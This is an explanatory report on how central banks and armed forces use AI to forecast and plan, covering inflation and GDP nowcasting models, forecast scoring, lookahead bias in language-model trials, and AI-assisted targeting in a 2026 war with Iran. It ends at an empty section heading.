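# Using AI to forecast and plan economic growth and warfare: the benefits claimed and the risks of relying on it

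## What it means to forecast and plan with AI, and why it is said to be harmless

Many central banks, finance ministries and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make some of the forecasts they act on, and a few also use it to draft the plans that follow. Economic forecasts mostly concern growth, inflation and jobs. In war and diplomacy, forecasts concern whether a conflict will break out and what an opponent will do next. The techniques overlap a good deal, and officials in both fields justify them with much the same argument, that a machine that only advises can do little harm.

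The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has used a machine-learning model of inflation when preparing policy since the end of 2022. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two quarters of 2025 the model pointed to higher core inflation (prices without energy and food) than the official projections did. Inflation was then 0.2 percentage points above those projections.

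The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and within two weeks its forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI tools were doing in seconds work that once took hours or days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

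### From data to action and back

Economic and military planning with AI follow the same steps. An institution collects data, a model turns the data into a forecast, and staff or software work out options. Someone with authority decides, the institution acts, and the action changes the world, which produces new data.

| Link | Central bank | Armed force |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prices, wages, business surveys | Drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports |
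| Forecast | Inflation over the coming quarters, with a range | What an object is, what the enemy will do next |
| Options | Hold, raise or cut the interest rate | Ways to carry out the mission, or a list of targets |
| Decision | A vote of the policy board | A commander's order |
| Action | A new interest rate | A strike or a movement of troops |
| New data | How borrowers, firms and the currency respond | Damage reports, the enemy's reply |

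Economic forecasts inform decisions through a slow and rather formal process. *Central banks' macroeconomic forecasts*, a survey by the Czech National Bank (CNB), found that every central bank in its sample organises its decisions around a forecast that experts prepare at regular intervals, using economic models, statistical methods and their own judgement. Central bankers have weeks to question a forecast, but a targeting officer may not have that long, because the military process can be much faster. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military's Maven Smart System can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes.

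The last link also makes forecasts hard to judge. Suppose a central bank expects inflation and raises interest rates, and the inflation never arrives. The forecast may have been wrong, or the policy may have worked, and no one can tell which from the inflation figure alone.

### Forecasts, nowcasts and plans

A forecast is a stated number or probability for something not yet known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a forecaster is asked on 1 July 2026 whether the initial estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% initially published for the first quarter. The forecaster answers with a probability, and the question names the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August as the source that will settle it.

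By 1 July that quarter had already ended and only the statistic was missing, so the example is close to a nowcast, which is an estimate of the current quarter's or month's figure made before the official statistic comes out. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) treats nowcasting as a standard task in the study of whole economies. Nowcasters look for data that are available sooner than official figures. The CNB, for instance, built an index from electricity consumption, motorway tolls and Google searches for unemployment benefits, and used it in 2023 to judge that demand was weak.

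A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a given action or a given event occurs. In *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, Michl (2026), the governor of the Czech National Bank, gives an example, though he has a stake in the account. In the second half of 2022, Czech inflation was near 18% and the bank's interest rate was 7%. The bank's standard model implied that the Czech koruna would strengthen only if the bank kept raising rates. The board held the rate at 7%, but by the spring of 2023 the koruna had reached a record high against the euro, and in February 2024 inflation was back at 2%. The example shows how such forecasts can fail and how much of them stays untested, since nobody will see what a rate of 10% would have done.

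A plan adds a goal and a choice of actions to a forecast. The Czech board's plan was to keep the rate at 7% until it was confident that inflation was returning to target, and meanwhile to argue publicly for a strong currency. Military planners call a worked-out option for carrying out a mission a "course of action". Every plan relies on conditional forecasts, usually several, which planners often don't write down.

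### Three kinds of tool

Statistical machine learning finds patterns in past data, usually tables of numbers or images. The ECB's inflation model is a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree uses simple questions (did wages grow faster than 3%?) to sort past periods into small groups of similar periods. To make a forecast, the program runs today's readings through every tree and pools what inflation did next in the matching groups. This gives a range of outcomes and their probabilities, so economists can see how likely a bad surprise is. Because the forecasts are pooled from past outcomes, the model cannot forecast an inflation rate outside the range in its training data. A related military method learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. In 2023, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described it as a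 way to find ships carrying illegal weapons around Iran.

Language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, so an economist can ask one for next year's inflation rate. The CNB's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes a trial of this kind and explicitly calls it a test. It presents the models' independence from any particular economic theory as an advantage, but that independence seems overstated, since the text they learn from is full of economists arguing for their theories. Still, language models widen the range of what machines can forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) separates time-series forecasting from judgmental forecasting, which covers such questions as who will win the 2028 US presidential election. Questions like that have no long record of comparable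 cases, and until recently forecasting them was a job for human experts.

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search for documents and run calculations, repeatedly if needed, before it answers. Institutions also combine different kinds of AI. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) used language software to turn notes from more than 22,000 conversations with firms into numerical indicators, then used those in a machine-learning model of wages. The Maven system combines image detection with a language model that recommends what to hit and with which weapon, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). Such a recommendation is already an option, which comes two steps after data in the chain.

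### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure the accuracy of numerical forecasts by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Squaring gives much more weight to large misses. If a forecast of inflation misses by 0.2 percentage points, the squared error is 0.04. If it misses by 0.4, the squared error is 0.16, four times as much. Economists often take the square root of the average to express the error in percentage points again.

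The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Lower scores are better. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores higher than that does worse than one who provides no information.

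The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. With a true chance of 60%, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 1.0 gives 0.40, so overconfidence worsens the score. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and no skill can reduce it. Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better, because one set may have been easier.

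Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and get a fairly good Brier score, while stating probabilities that are too extreme. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* therefore measures calibration separately, since anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right. A precaution that costs 1 million euros and prevents a loss of 10 million is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 10%. If a forecaster says 5% for losses that occur 15% of the time, the error adds only 0.01 to the average Brier score, but anyone relying on the forecast will wrongly skip the precaution every time.

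Ranges need calibration too. The band the ECB economists published runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the model's forecasts, so it ought to contain the outcome about two times in three. Arce and colleagues show that outcomes in 2025 generally fell within the band, but four quarters are far too few to tell a well-calibrated band from one that is somewhat too wide or too narrow.

### Why only unseen outcomes count

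These scores mean little if the model had already seen the outcomes it was asked to predict. A flexible enough model can reproduce any past record, including its random variation, and still fail to predict the next quarter. Forecasters therefore rely on out-of-sample tests, which use outcomes that had not yet happened, or that the model could not have seen, when it made the forecast.

Language models are harder to test on past events because their training text may include the outcomes. A model trained on text up to 2024 has been exposed to accounts of the inflation of 2022. Given a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve and asked where inflation is heading, it may give the right answer from memory. This false accuracy is called lookahead bias. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested for such memory by giving models only a date and asking whether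 US growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Six of seven modern models beat a comparison model whose training text always ended before the outcome. Guessing also had to be measured. Some models that could not have seen most of the answers in training still scored up to 0.64 on a scale where chance gives 0.5, apparently because they associated certain eras with strong growth.

It is less clear whether memory inflates actual economic forecasts. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents in real-time nowcasts of growth and inflation, they found no benefit from memory that remained after statistical correction. But for growth, their test could reliably detect only reductions of at least about 9 to 13 percent in the typical error, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. For stock returns, which provide many more observations, *DatedGPT* (2026) found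 a clear advantage for models whose training text covered the period they were predicting.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that telling a model to ignore what came later may not help. If a test shows contamination, the paper recommends using only data from after the model's training ended. Another remedy is to train a model from scratch on text up to a fixed year, as researchers did with the twelve small models in the *DatedGPT* series. Agents are harder to test because an agent with a search engine can find a page written after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that leaks of many kinds make published results hard to trust, and that even a score from a test without leaks may not carry over to real forecasting. The safest test is a live one, in which the forecaster commits to an answer before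 the outcome is known.

### The case for harmlessness

The case that AI forecasting is harmless has four parts, and few of its defenders state all of them at once:

1. The tools only inform.
2. They are at least as accurate as the people they assist.
3. Better information makes for steadier growth and fewer wars.
4. People keep the decision.

The strongest argument that using AI to forecast and plan is harmless is that free information cannot hurt a sensible decision-maker, because she can always ignore it. By this argument, she will also choose better on average if the information is more accurate than what she had before, and she can use her judgement to catch the machine's mistakes because she remains in charge.

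Central bankers insist that AI tools only inform their decisions. In *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, the RBA's governor, Michele Bullock, said, "We are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy". Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made a similar distinction for military use in Fox News' 2023 report *Pentagon moving to ensure human control*, saying, "Help us make a better decision, don't make the decision for us." The distinction is less clear in practice. Arce and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the ECB's model may reduce the need for expert judgement, which the model is supposed to inform.

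Forecasting companies make the boldest claims about accuracy. Dan Schwarz, a founder of FutureSearch, told Hürriyet Daily News that by 2030 today's decision-making would look like "complete Stone Age thinking". The technical report *AIA Forecaster* describes its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments. Its evidence includes a test on 498 questions from an existing benchmark, and Paleka and colleagues' concerns about leakage apply to tests of that kind. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in early September 2026. This is better evidence because contestants forecast events that have not yet happened. The central banks make narrower claims. Bullock says only that the RBA's wage nowcasts beat a traditional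 economic model, which is a lower bar than beating the bank's staff.

The hope of fewer wars comes mainly from peace-building groups. In *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, Lena Slachmuijlder, who co-chairs the Council on Tech and Social Cohesion, writes of "tools that can detect war before it starts". Her leading example is the company Rhombus, which she says forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. Taken at face value, that forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.04, but we can't judge the company's calibration from one success without knowing which other wars it gave an 80% chance and whether they happened. In economics, Michl argues that a model like the ECB's helps his bank see the risk of renewed inflation early and separate the pressures it can influence from those it cannot. Both hopes depend on the better forecast reaching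 someone who wants stability. Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems.

Nearly everyone says that people will keep making the decisions. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), Melissa Johnson, the chief buyer of equipment for US Special Operations Command, says of AI that "it's not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it". Her commander, Adm. Frank Bradley, was less categorical at the same conference, saying he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit if humans were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended. In the speech *Imagine a world where algorithms and technology assist us*, the CNB's governor, Michl (2025), promised that "our values keep us firmly grounded"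 but also expected the bank to automate some decisions in its supervision of financial firms.

The claim that AI forecasts accurately also weakens the claim that people still make the decisions. If a model forecasts better than the economist or officer who reads its output, overruling it will usually make things worse, so a conscientious official should rarely do so and has little reason to check it closely. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that something like this happened in Gaza. He said the Israeli military ran tests and decided it was comfortable with the margin of error, and its operators then accepted the machine's recommendations "pretty uncritically".

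## Forecasting growth and inflation with machine learning

Economics is a good field for comparing machines' forecasts with those of the people they assist, because statistical offices publish the outcomes every month or quarter. So far, machine-learning models have roughly matched central bank staff in ordinary times. Both the models and official forecasts often fail badly when the economy stops behaving as it did in the training data.

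### How economists build a GDP nowcast

GDP figures arrive late. Ambriško (2022) notes that the Czech national accounts for a quarter usually come out at the beginning of the third month of the next quarter, about five months after the quarter began. Even the quicker "flash" estimate takes about a month after the quarter ends. A central bank has to set interest rates in the meantime, so its economists make a nowcast, in roughly these steps:

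1. They choose indicators. For its Rushin index of economic activity, the CNB tested about 200 and kept ten, four of them weekly and six monthly. According to the Czech National Bank's *The Rushin*, each had to make economic sense, correlate reasonably well with GDP growth and move together with the others. Electricity consumption represents industry, and truck mileage on German toll roads represents foreign trade.
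2. They make the indicators comparable. Electricity use rises in cold weather and trucks stop at Christmas, so economists remove the usual seasonal pattern and convert each series into a growth rate.
3. They estimate how the indicators moved with GDP in past quarters. The simplest tool is a bridge equation, a linear regression that the ECB lists among the models central banks use most.
4. They fill the gaps. Halfway through a quarter, electricity data may run to last week while factory output is still missing for the whole period, so a model has to estimate the missing months.
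5. They calculate growth, and do so again whenever new data arrive.

Suppose past quarters give GDP growth = 0.3 + 0.10 × growth in truck mileage + 0.15 × growth in electricity use. If mileage is up 2% and electricity use is down 1%, the nowcast is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.15, or 0.35%. If the electricity figure falls to −2% two weeks later, the nowcast drops to 0.2%.

Machine learning mostly changes the third step. An equation with two indicators is easy to estimate, but one with a thousand can't be estimated reliably from perhaps a hundred quarters of data, because many different equations would fit the past perfectly and give different estimates for the present. The French Treasury's *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets* (2020) used more than a thousand series. It found that random forests and dynamic factor models (which compress many series into a few common trends) predicted GDP better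 than some traditional models at the beginning of a quarter, when hard data on that quarter are scarcest.

### How a random forest works

A random forest is made of the same kind of decision trees as the ECB's inflation model. To grow one tree, the program starts with all past quarters in a single group. It tries every indicator and every possible cut-off, and picks the split that makes GDP growth most similar within each of the two groups. The first split might separate quarters in which truck mileage fell by more than 1% from all the others. The program keeps splitting the groups this way until they are small. To nowcast the present quarter, it follows the splits down to one group and takes the average growth of the quarters in it.

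A single tree forecasts poorly because it depends too much on the particular quarters used to grow it. Removing a few quarters may move the first split to a different indicator, which changes everything below it. A forest uses this instability to produce varied trees and averages their forecasts. The program grows each tree on a random sample of the quarters and usually considers only a random selection of indicators at each split.

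Averaging helps more when the trees differ more. If each of B trees has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two trees have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. With 1,000 trees, the second term almost vanishes. If each tree has a typical random error of 0.6 percentage points, the average of 1,000 trees would typically be off by about 0.02 points if their errors were uncorrelated, but by 0.3 points if the correlation were 0.25. Growing more trees would barely reduce that error. The randomness is useful because giving the trees different data lowers the correlation. But if something happens that has no precedent in the data, all the trees will miss it, and averaging them won't help.

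Tree-based models also have a weakness when the economy is calm. Much of what economists can predict follows nearly straight lines (next quarter's unemployment is mostly this quarter's plus a small change), and a tree can only approximate a straight line with steps. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes it as a familiar experience to give a random forest a large set of indicators and get a less accurate forecast than one based only on the variable's last four values.

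### The Czech comparison

Gawthorpe's *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (2021) found that a random forest predicted the Czech economy one step ahead better than the finance ministry and the Czech National Bank (CNB) had. The CNB began adding machine learning to its GDP nowcasts in 2023 and has since compared a random forest with its own economists, using the same data on the same day. The forest has 1,000 trees and nobody adjusts its output, while the economists combine all the bank's models with their own judgement. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports average errors of 0.22 percentage points for the random forest and 0.21 for the economists.

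Michl presented the result in a lecture at Kyoto University titled *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. He expects the machine to outperform economists soon. This live result is more credible than Gawthorpe's, but it shows the machine only matching economists, whereas the machine in the earlier study outperformed its benchmark.

The sample is small, though, because a quarterly comparison that began in 2023 can contain at most 15 quarters by November 2026. If the machine's error and the economists' error typically differ by 0.15 points in a quarter, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other, the uncertainty around the average difference is about 0.08 points either way. The economists could really be better by 0.09 points, or the machine by 0.07, and 15 quarters would be too few to tell.

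GDP revisions add to the uncertainty. The statistical office first put Czech growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.4%, below the central bank's official forecast of 0.6%, according to Šindel's *Česká ekonomika zrychlila, za očekáváním ČNB ale opět zaostala* (2026). By October, the figure was 0.3%, according to RTTNews' *Czech Q3 GDP Growth Improves Less Than Expected* (2026). The 0.1-point revision is ten times the gap between the machine and the economists, and it raises the central bank's error from 0.2 points to 0.3.

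An error of 0.2 points is also less impressive when growth is only a few tenths of a percent. Someone who simply repeated the latest published growth rate would have missed by 0.2 points in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to prove much, but they show why a comparison of staff and machine forecasts should include a naive forecast, since the two could be equally accurate without either being much use.

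The economists may also have seen the random forest's estimate. If "all the bank's models" includes the forest, the comparison measures how much people and the other models improve on it, and so far they have added almost nothing. That may be the more useful finding for a bank deciding how much staff time to spend on nowcasts. It applies only to years without a collapse like that of 2020.

### Forecasting a range of inflation rates

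A quantile regression forest, such as the ECB's inflation model, gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number. The program grows the trees in the same way, but it keeps the individual past outcomes in each matching group as well as their average. It gives large weights to past quarters that often land in the same group as the present one, and zero weight to any that never do. The weights add up to one.

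Imagine that only five past quarters receive any weight:

| Inflation that followed | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.0% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2.2% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3.4% | 0.15 | 1.00 |

An ordinary random forest would give only the weighted average, 2.36%. A quantile forest also gives percentiles, using the running total of the weights. The 16th percentile is 2.0%, because the total first passes 0.16 there, and the 84th is 2.6%. If the official projection is 2.0%, this forest gives a 60% chance that inflation will be higher, which would be a reason to review the projection.

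The ECB uses its model in much this way. According to Arce and colleagues, the model draws on 60 variables, covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions, whereas the standard models use only a handful. When the official projection lies near or below the bottom of the model's range, the economists take this as a sign that inflation may exceed the projection. The warnings for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 proved right. In the other two quarters, the projection lay closer to the middle of the range and was more accurate. The model can also show which variables are behind a change in the forecast. In 2025 they were mainly wages and firms' expectations of their own selling prices.

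So the model was right about all four quarters, although guessing by coin toss would give the same result one time in 16. It also had a timing advantage, because ECB staff make official projections once a quarter but update the model several times. For the first quarter of 2025 they ran it on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January, and the official projection used information from the middle of that period. The last run used about two months of extra data, which may explain some of the model's apparent accuracy. Frequent updates are still useful to an institution that wants early warnings.

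The CNB has built a similar model for Czech inflation, described in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), which Michl co-wrote. To get a single forecast from the range, the model varies the weights on different parts of the range over time, rather than always taking the average or the median. This beat both the average and the median, as well as conventional linear models. The paper explains individual forecasts using Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its inputs according to how much each one changes the result, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

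GDP has been harder to forecast with machine learning. Arce and colleagues mention that the ECB recently added its quantile forest to its tools for nowcasting growth, but Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, still describe the machine-learning methods used for this as experimental. The ECB still relies mainly on its traditional models, which it has used since 2015 and recently revised because the shocks since 2020 had disrupted them.

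### When the economy changes

A structural break is a change in the relationships between economic variables that makes the past a poor guide to the future. A random forest can't forecast growth outside the range of its past data, so if the worst quarter in that data was a fall of 3%, it can't forecast a fall of 8%, however far motorway traffic drops. A bridge equation can forecast the larger fall because it extends a line beyond the data, but the relationship that line describes may not hold there.

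A subtler failure occurs when an indicator keeps moving as it always has but no longer means the same thing. There is an example in Goulet Coulombe's comparison of several machine-learning methods with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects working economists' predictions. He forecast six US economic variables one, two and four quarters ahead and split the results into two periods. The first ran from 2007 to 2019, and the second from 2021 or 2022, depending on the variable, to early 2025.

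Goulet Coulombe's own method, LGB+, combines small decision trees with linear corrections. Its typical error for unemployment one quarter ahead was 33% smaller before COVID, and 39% larger afterwards, than that of a simple benchmark that uses only the last four values of unemployment. After the interest-rate rises of 2022, output of materials such as those used for nondurable goods pointed to a recession, as it had before earlier downturns, but none came. Goulet Coulombe attributes the false signal to the unusual supply chains of the post-pandemic economy. He finds that, of the forecasts of real activity he compared, only the survey's did not predict a recession. The predicted slowdown did occur in housing.

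The table gives the typical error of forecasts one quarter ahead as a multiple of the benchmark's error, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the benchmark's. Kernel ridge regression fits smooth curves instead of steps.

| | Random forest, before → after COVID | Kernel ridge, before → after | Surveyed economists, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 → 1.43 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
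| GDP | 0.93 → 1.06 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 → 1.06 | 1.06 → 1.36 | 1.21 → 0.89 |
| Inflation | 0.96 → 1.18 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 1.59 |

Goulet Coulombe concludes that most models that did well before COVID struggled afterwards, and vice versa. He says the surveyed economists did solidly in both periods except on inflation, and credits their judgement and up-to-date information when policy changes abruptly. His results support this well for industrial production and for unemployment at longer horizons, where the survey's error a year ahead was half the benchmark's, but not for GDP one or two quarters ahead, where the economists did worse than the random forest after COVID. On inflation, the economists' forecasts went from the best of the three columns above to the worst.

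There are two reasons to read the later figures cautiously. The benchmark did very badly on unemployment and industrial production after COVID, so any model that avoided the worst mistakes looks good by comparison, and the second period contains only 13 to 17 quarters. Still, the comparison shows that a good record before 2020 was little help in choosing a model for 2022. An institution that picks its forecasting model by past accuracy, as most would, could easily have picked one that was about to fail.

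### The record of official forecasts

Official forecasters, who combine models with judgement, have no better record at such moments. In September 2008 ECB staff projected that the euro area would grow by between 0.6% and 1.8% in 2009, but it shrank by more than 4%. In December 2019 they projected growth of 1.1% for 2020, and the economy shrank by about 6%. In December 2021 they projected inflation of 3.2% for 2022, and it reached 8.4%. These forecasts cover a whole year, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of a quarterly nowcast. But the ECB's model earned its good reputation in 2025 by pointing to misses of 0.2 points, while the most damaging misses were about 5 points or more.

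The three failures had different causes. Eraslan and colleagues call the pandemic's economic swings almost impossible to forecast in real time, and it would be unfair to blame any model for not predicting a virus. The failure to forecast the inflation of 2021–22 is harder to excuse, because inflation built up over many months while forecasters kept expecting it to fade.

Part of the explanation is that standard economic models tend to forecast a quick return to long-run averages, as Tomáš Adam, an adviser to the CNB's governor, told e15 (*Velký experiment v ČNB. Michl poslal na inflaci umělou inteligenci*). Suppose a model assumes that 70% of any gap between inflation and a 2% target survives each quarter. With inflation at 10%, it forecasts 7.6% next quarter and 3.9% a year ahead. If inflation then rises to 12%, the model again forecasts a rapid fall, and it stays wrong for as long as the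 rise continues. The same assumption helps once inflation starts to fall. In the CNB's trial on past data, a language model did better than the bank's own model while inflation was rising, but the bank's model was the most accurate as inflation fell in 2023 and 2024.

Official forecasts are fairly accurate in calmer conditions. The Czech National Bank's *Jak přesně vidí náš palantír?* ("How accurately does our crystal ball see?") reports that more than nine in ten of the bank's short-term inflation forecasts miss by less than one percentage point. But a board that relies on such a record should check when the larger misses occurred. If they clustered during a surge in inflation, the forecasts were least reliable when interest-rate decisions mattered most.

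The war with Iran has been a new test of economic forecasting. In the first quarter of 2026, professional forecasters surveyed by the ECB expected euro area inflation of 1.8% for the year (ECB, 2026). One quarter later, they expected 2.7% (ECB, 2026). Inflation in May was 3.2%, with energy prices up 10.9% on the year (ECB, 2026).

Czech forecasters had a similar experience, mainly with growth. In February the CNB expected the economy to grow by 2.9% in 2026, and in May it cut this to 2.5%, as Newstream's *ČNB zhoršila výhled ekonomiky. Růst bude slabší a inflace vyšší* (2026) reported. By November the forecast was 1.7%. A war is hard to foresee from wages, surveys and truck mileage, but the later cuts had another cause. Newstream's *Česká ekonomika příští rok zrychlí. Ale za cenu vyšší inflace a dluhů* (2026) explains that economists had already included the war in their earlier forecasts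 but assumed it would end within weeks. In November, when little of the year was left to forecast, the CNB, the finance ministry, the Czech Banking Association and the European Commission all put growth for 2026 at 1.7% or 1.8%.

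## Language models as economic forecasters

A language model can make a forecast from a question alone, without the table of past data that a random forest needs. The first tests of language models' economic forecasts were very favourable, but most of them are hard to trust because of lookahead bias.

### Asking for a number

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used a typical request. The request contains a date, a question about US consumer price inflation in that month and each of the next 12, and an instruction not to use information that was unavailable on that date. The model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations, so the same request can produce different numbers. Researchers usually repeat the request and take the average or the median.

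A language model produces a forecast from patterns in its training text and whatever the researcher adds to the request, without anyone estimating an equation. The researcher may add only a date, or may include recent statistics, a central bank statement or search results.

Waiting for real outcomes takes years, so most researchers test forecasts on past periods instead. In 2025, for example, they might ask a model for a forecast "as of" January 2019 and check it against what happened. Economists call this a pseudo out-of-sample test. It works reasonably well for a statistical model, because researchers can delete the later data before estimating the model. They can't delete anything from a finished language model, so they can only tell it to ignore what came later.

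### Panels of imitation economists

Several of the favourable studies imitate surveys of professional forecasters. Lundgaard Hansen and colleagues (2025) built profiles of real participants in the US survey, using their education, employers and jobs, and had a language model answer as each of them. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), these synthetic forecasters often outperformed the human experts.

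In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) ran a similar experiment for the euro area at the Bank of Italy. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 2,368 short biographies of invented experts and had it answer 50 rounds of the ECB's survey as each expert. Every request included the latest ECB press release and current economic data. In the 44 rounds up to 2023, the model's median answer was about as accurate as the human median. Both missed the following year's inflation by about one percentage point on average, so the model was not just reproducing the actual outcomes.

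The other six rounds, from early 2024 to mid-2025, are more informative because GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023. The table shows the average misses in percentage points.

| | This year: model | This year: humans | Next year: model | Next year: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Core inflation | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
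| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

This is the best evidence from the survey studies, since memory of the outcomes can hardly explain it. But the prompts apparently included the human panel's earlier median forecasts, so the model could look about as good as the experts by staying close to their last answer. Iadisernia and Camassa list these forecasts among the information that future tests should remove.

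Six rounds are also too few to reach the 1% significance level that the paper reports throughout, because a panel with even odds in each round would win all six by luck one time in 64 (1.6%). The calculation seems to count thousands of nearly identical answers as separate evidence.

The answers were nearly identical. For the current year's inflation, their standard deviation was 0.03 points, against 0.16 for the humans. Removing the biographies changed the average error by only 0.01 points, although Lundgaard Hansen and colleagues had found that the profiles they used helped. In effect, Iadisernia and Camassa asked one forecaster 2,368 times. Averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. A central bank that treats disagreement among forecasters as a sign of uncertainty would also see almost no uncertainty in these answers.

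### A live test at the San Francisco Fed

To test GPT-4 Turbo on months that had not happened yet, Alam and colleagues asked it for an inflation nowcast every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025. It was the latest OpenAI model when they set up the test. In October 2025 they sent the request again with false dates from January 2019 to April 2024. They averaged the nowcasts for each month and compared them with the inflation nowcasts that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes daily.

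They treat April 2023 as the end of GPT-4 Turbo's training text, though OpenAI has also given December 2023. That gives three periods:

| | In hindsight, before the cutoff | In hindsight, after the cutoff | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
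| Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

The ratio is the fairest comparison because inflation was much more stable in the later periods and therefore easier to forecast. Before the cutoff, GPT-4 Turbo appeared reasonably competitive with the Cleveland Fed. In live use, its typical error was about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed, and it predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than chance. The drop in the ratio from 12.8 to 7.3 probably means little, since each period lasted only about a year and the Cleveland Fed's errors were very small.

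The longer forecasts were worse in a different way. They started from about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths regardless of when the model produced them, so a board watching them for a year would have learned almost nothing from the updates.

Alam and colleagues also found what looks like a leak of later data into the model's forecasts. For each day of May 2021, they asked the model to forecast inflation in May 2022 as if it were that day. In 17.5% of cases it answered 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, so a forecaster in 2021 would have had little reason to choose 8.6%.

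This is strong evidence against hindsight tests but weaker evidence against language models, because GPT-4 Turbo had no web access and the request contained no economic data. In the live months it had to forecast without the previous month's inflation rate, and a professional economist would do badly under those conditions too. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing results to the request, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

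The Czech National Bank (CNB) published a trial of OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 in February 2025. It was a hindsight test, a kind that has given misleading results in economic forecasting. Researchers told the models to assume an earlier date and "no access to any later information". Over the whole period, o1's typical error one year ahead was 5.28 percentage points, compared with 5.48 for the bank's main model and 6.63 for financial analysts. During the surge in inflation, o1 was slightly more accurate than the bank's model, with a typical error of 7.94 points against 8.41. Afterwards the bank's model was more accurate by a wider margin, with a typical error of 0.50 points against o1's 1.81.

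Some of o1's forecasts were off by nearly eight points, so it was not simply reciting the figures. But it pointed to rising inflation earlier than the analysts did, which either foresight or a vague memory of the surge would explain. The CNB warned that such models are less reliable outside their training data. A TikTok video misrepresented the trial as an announcement that the bank would forecast inflation with ChatGPT, a claim that Lead Stories corrected in *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI* (2025).

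### Detecting memory

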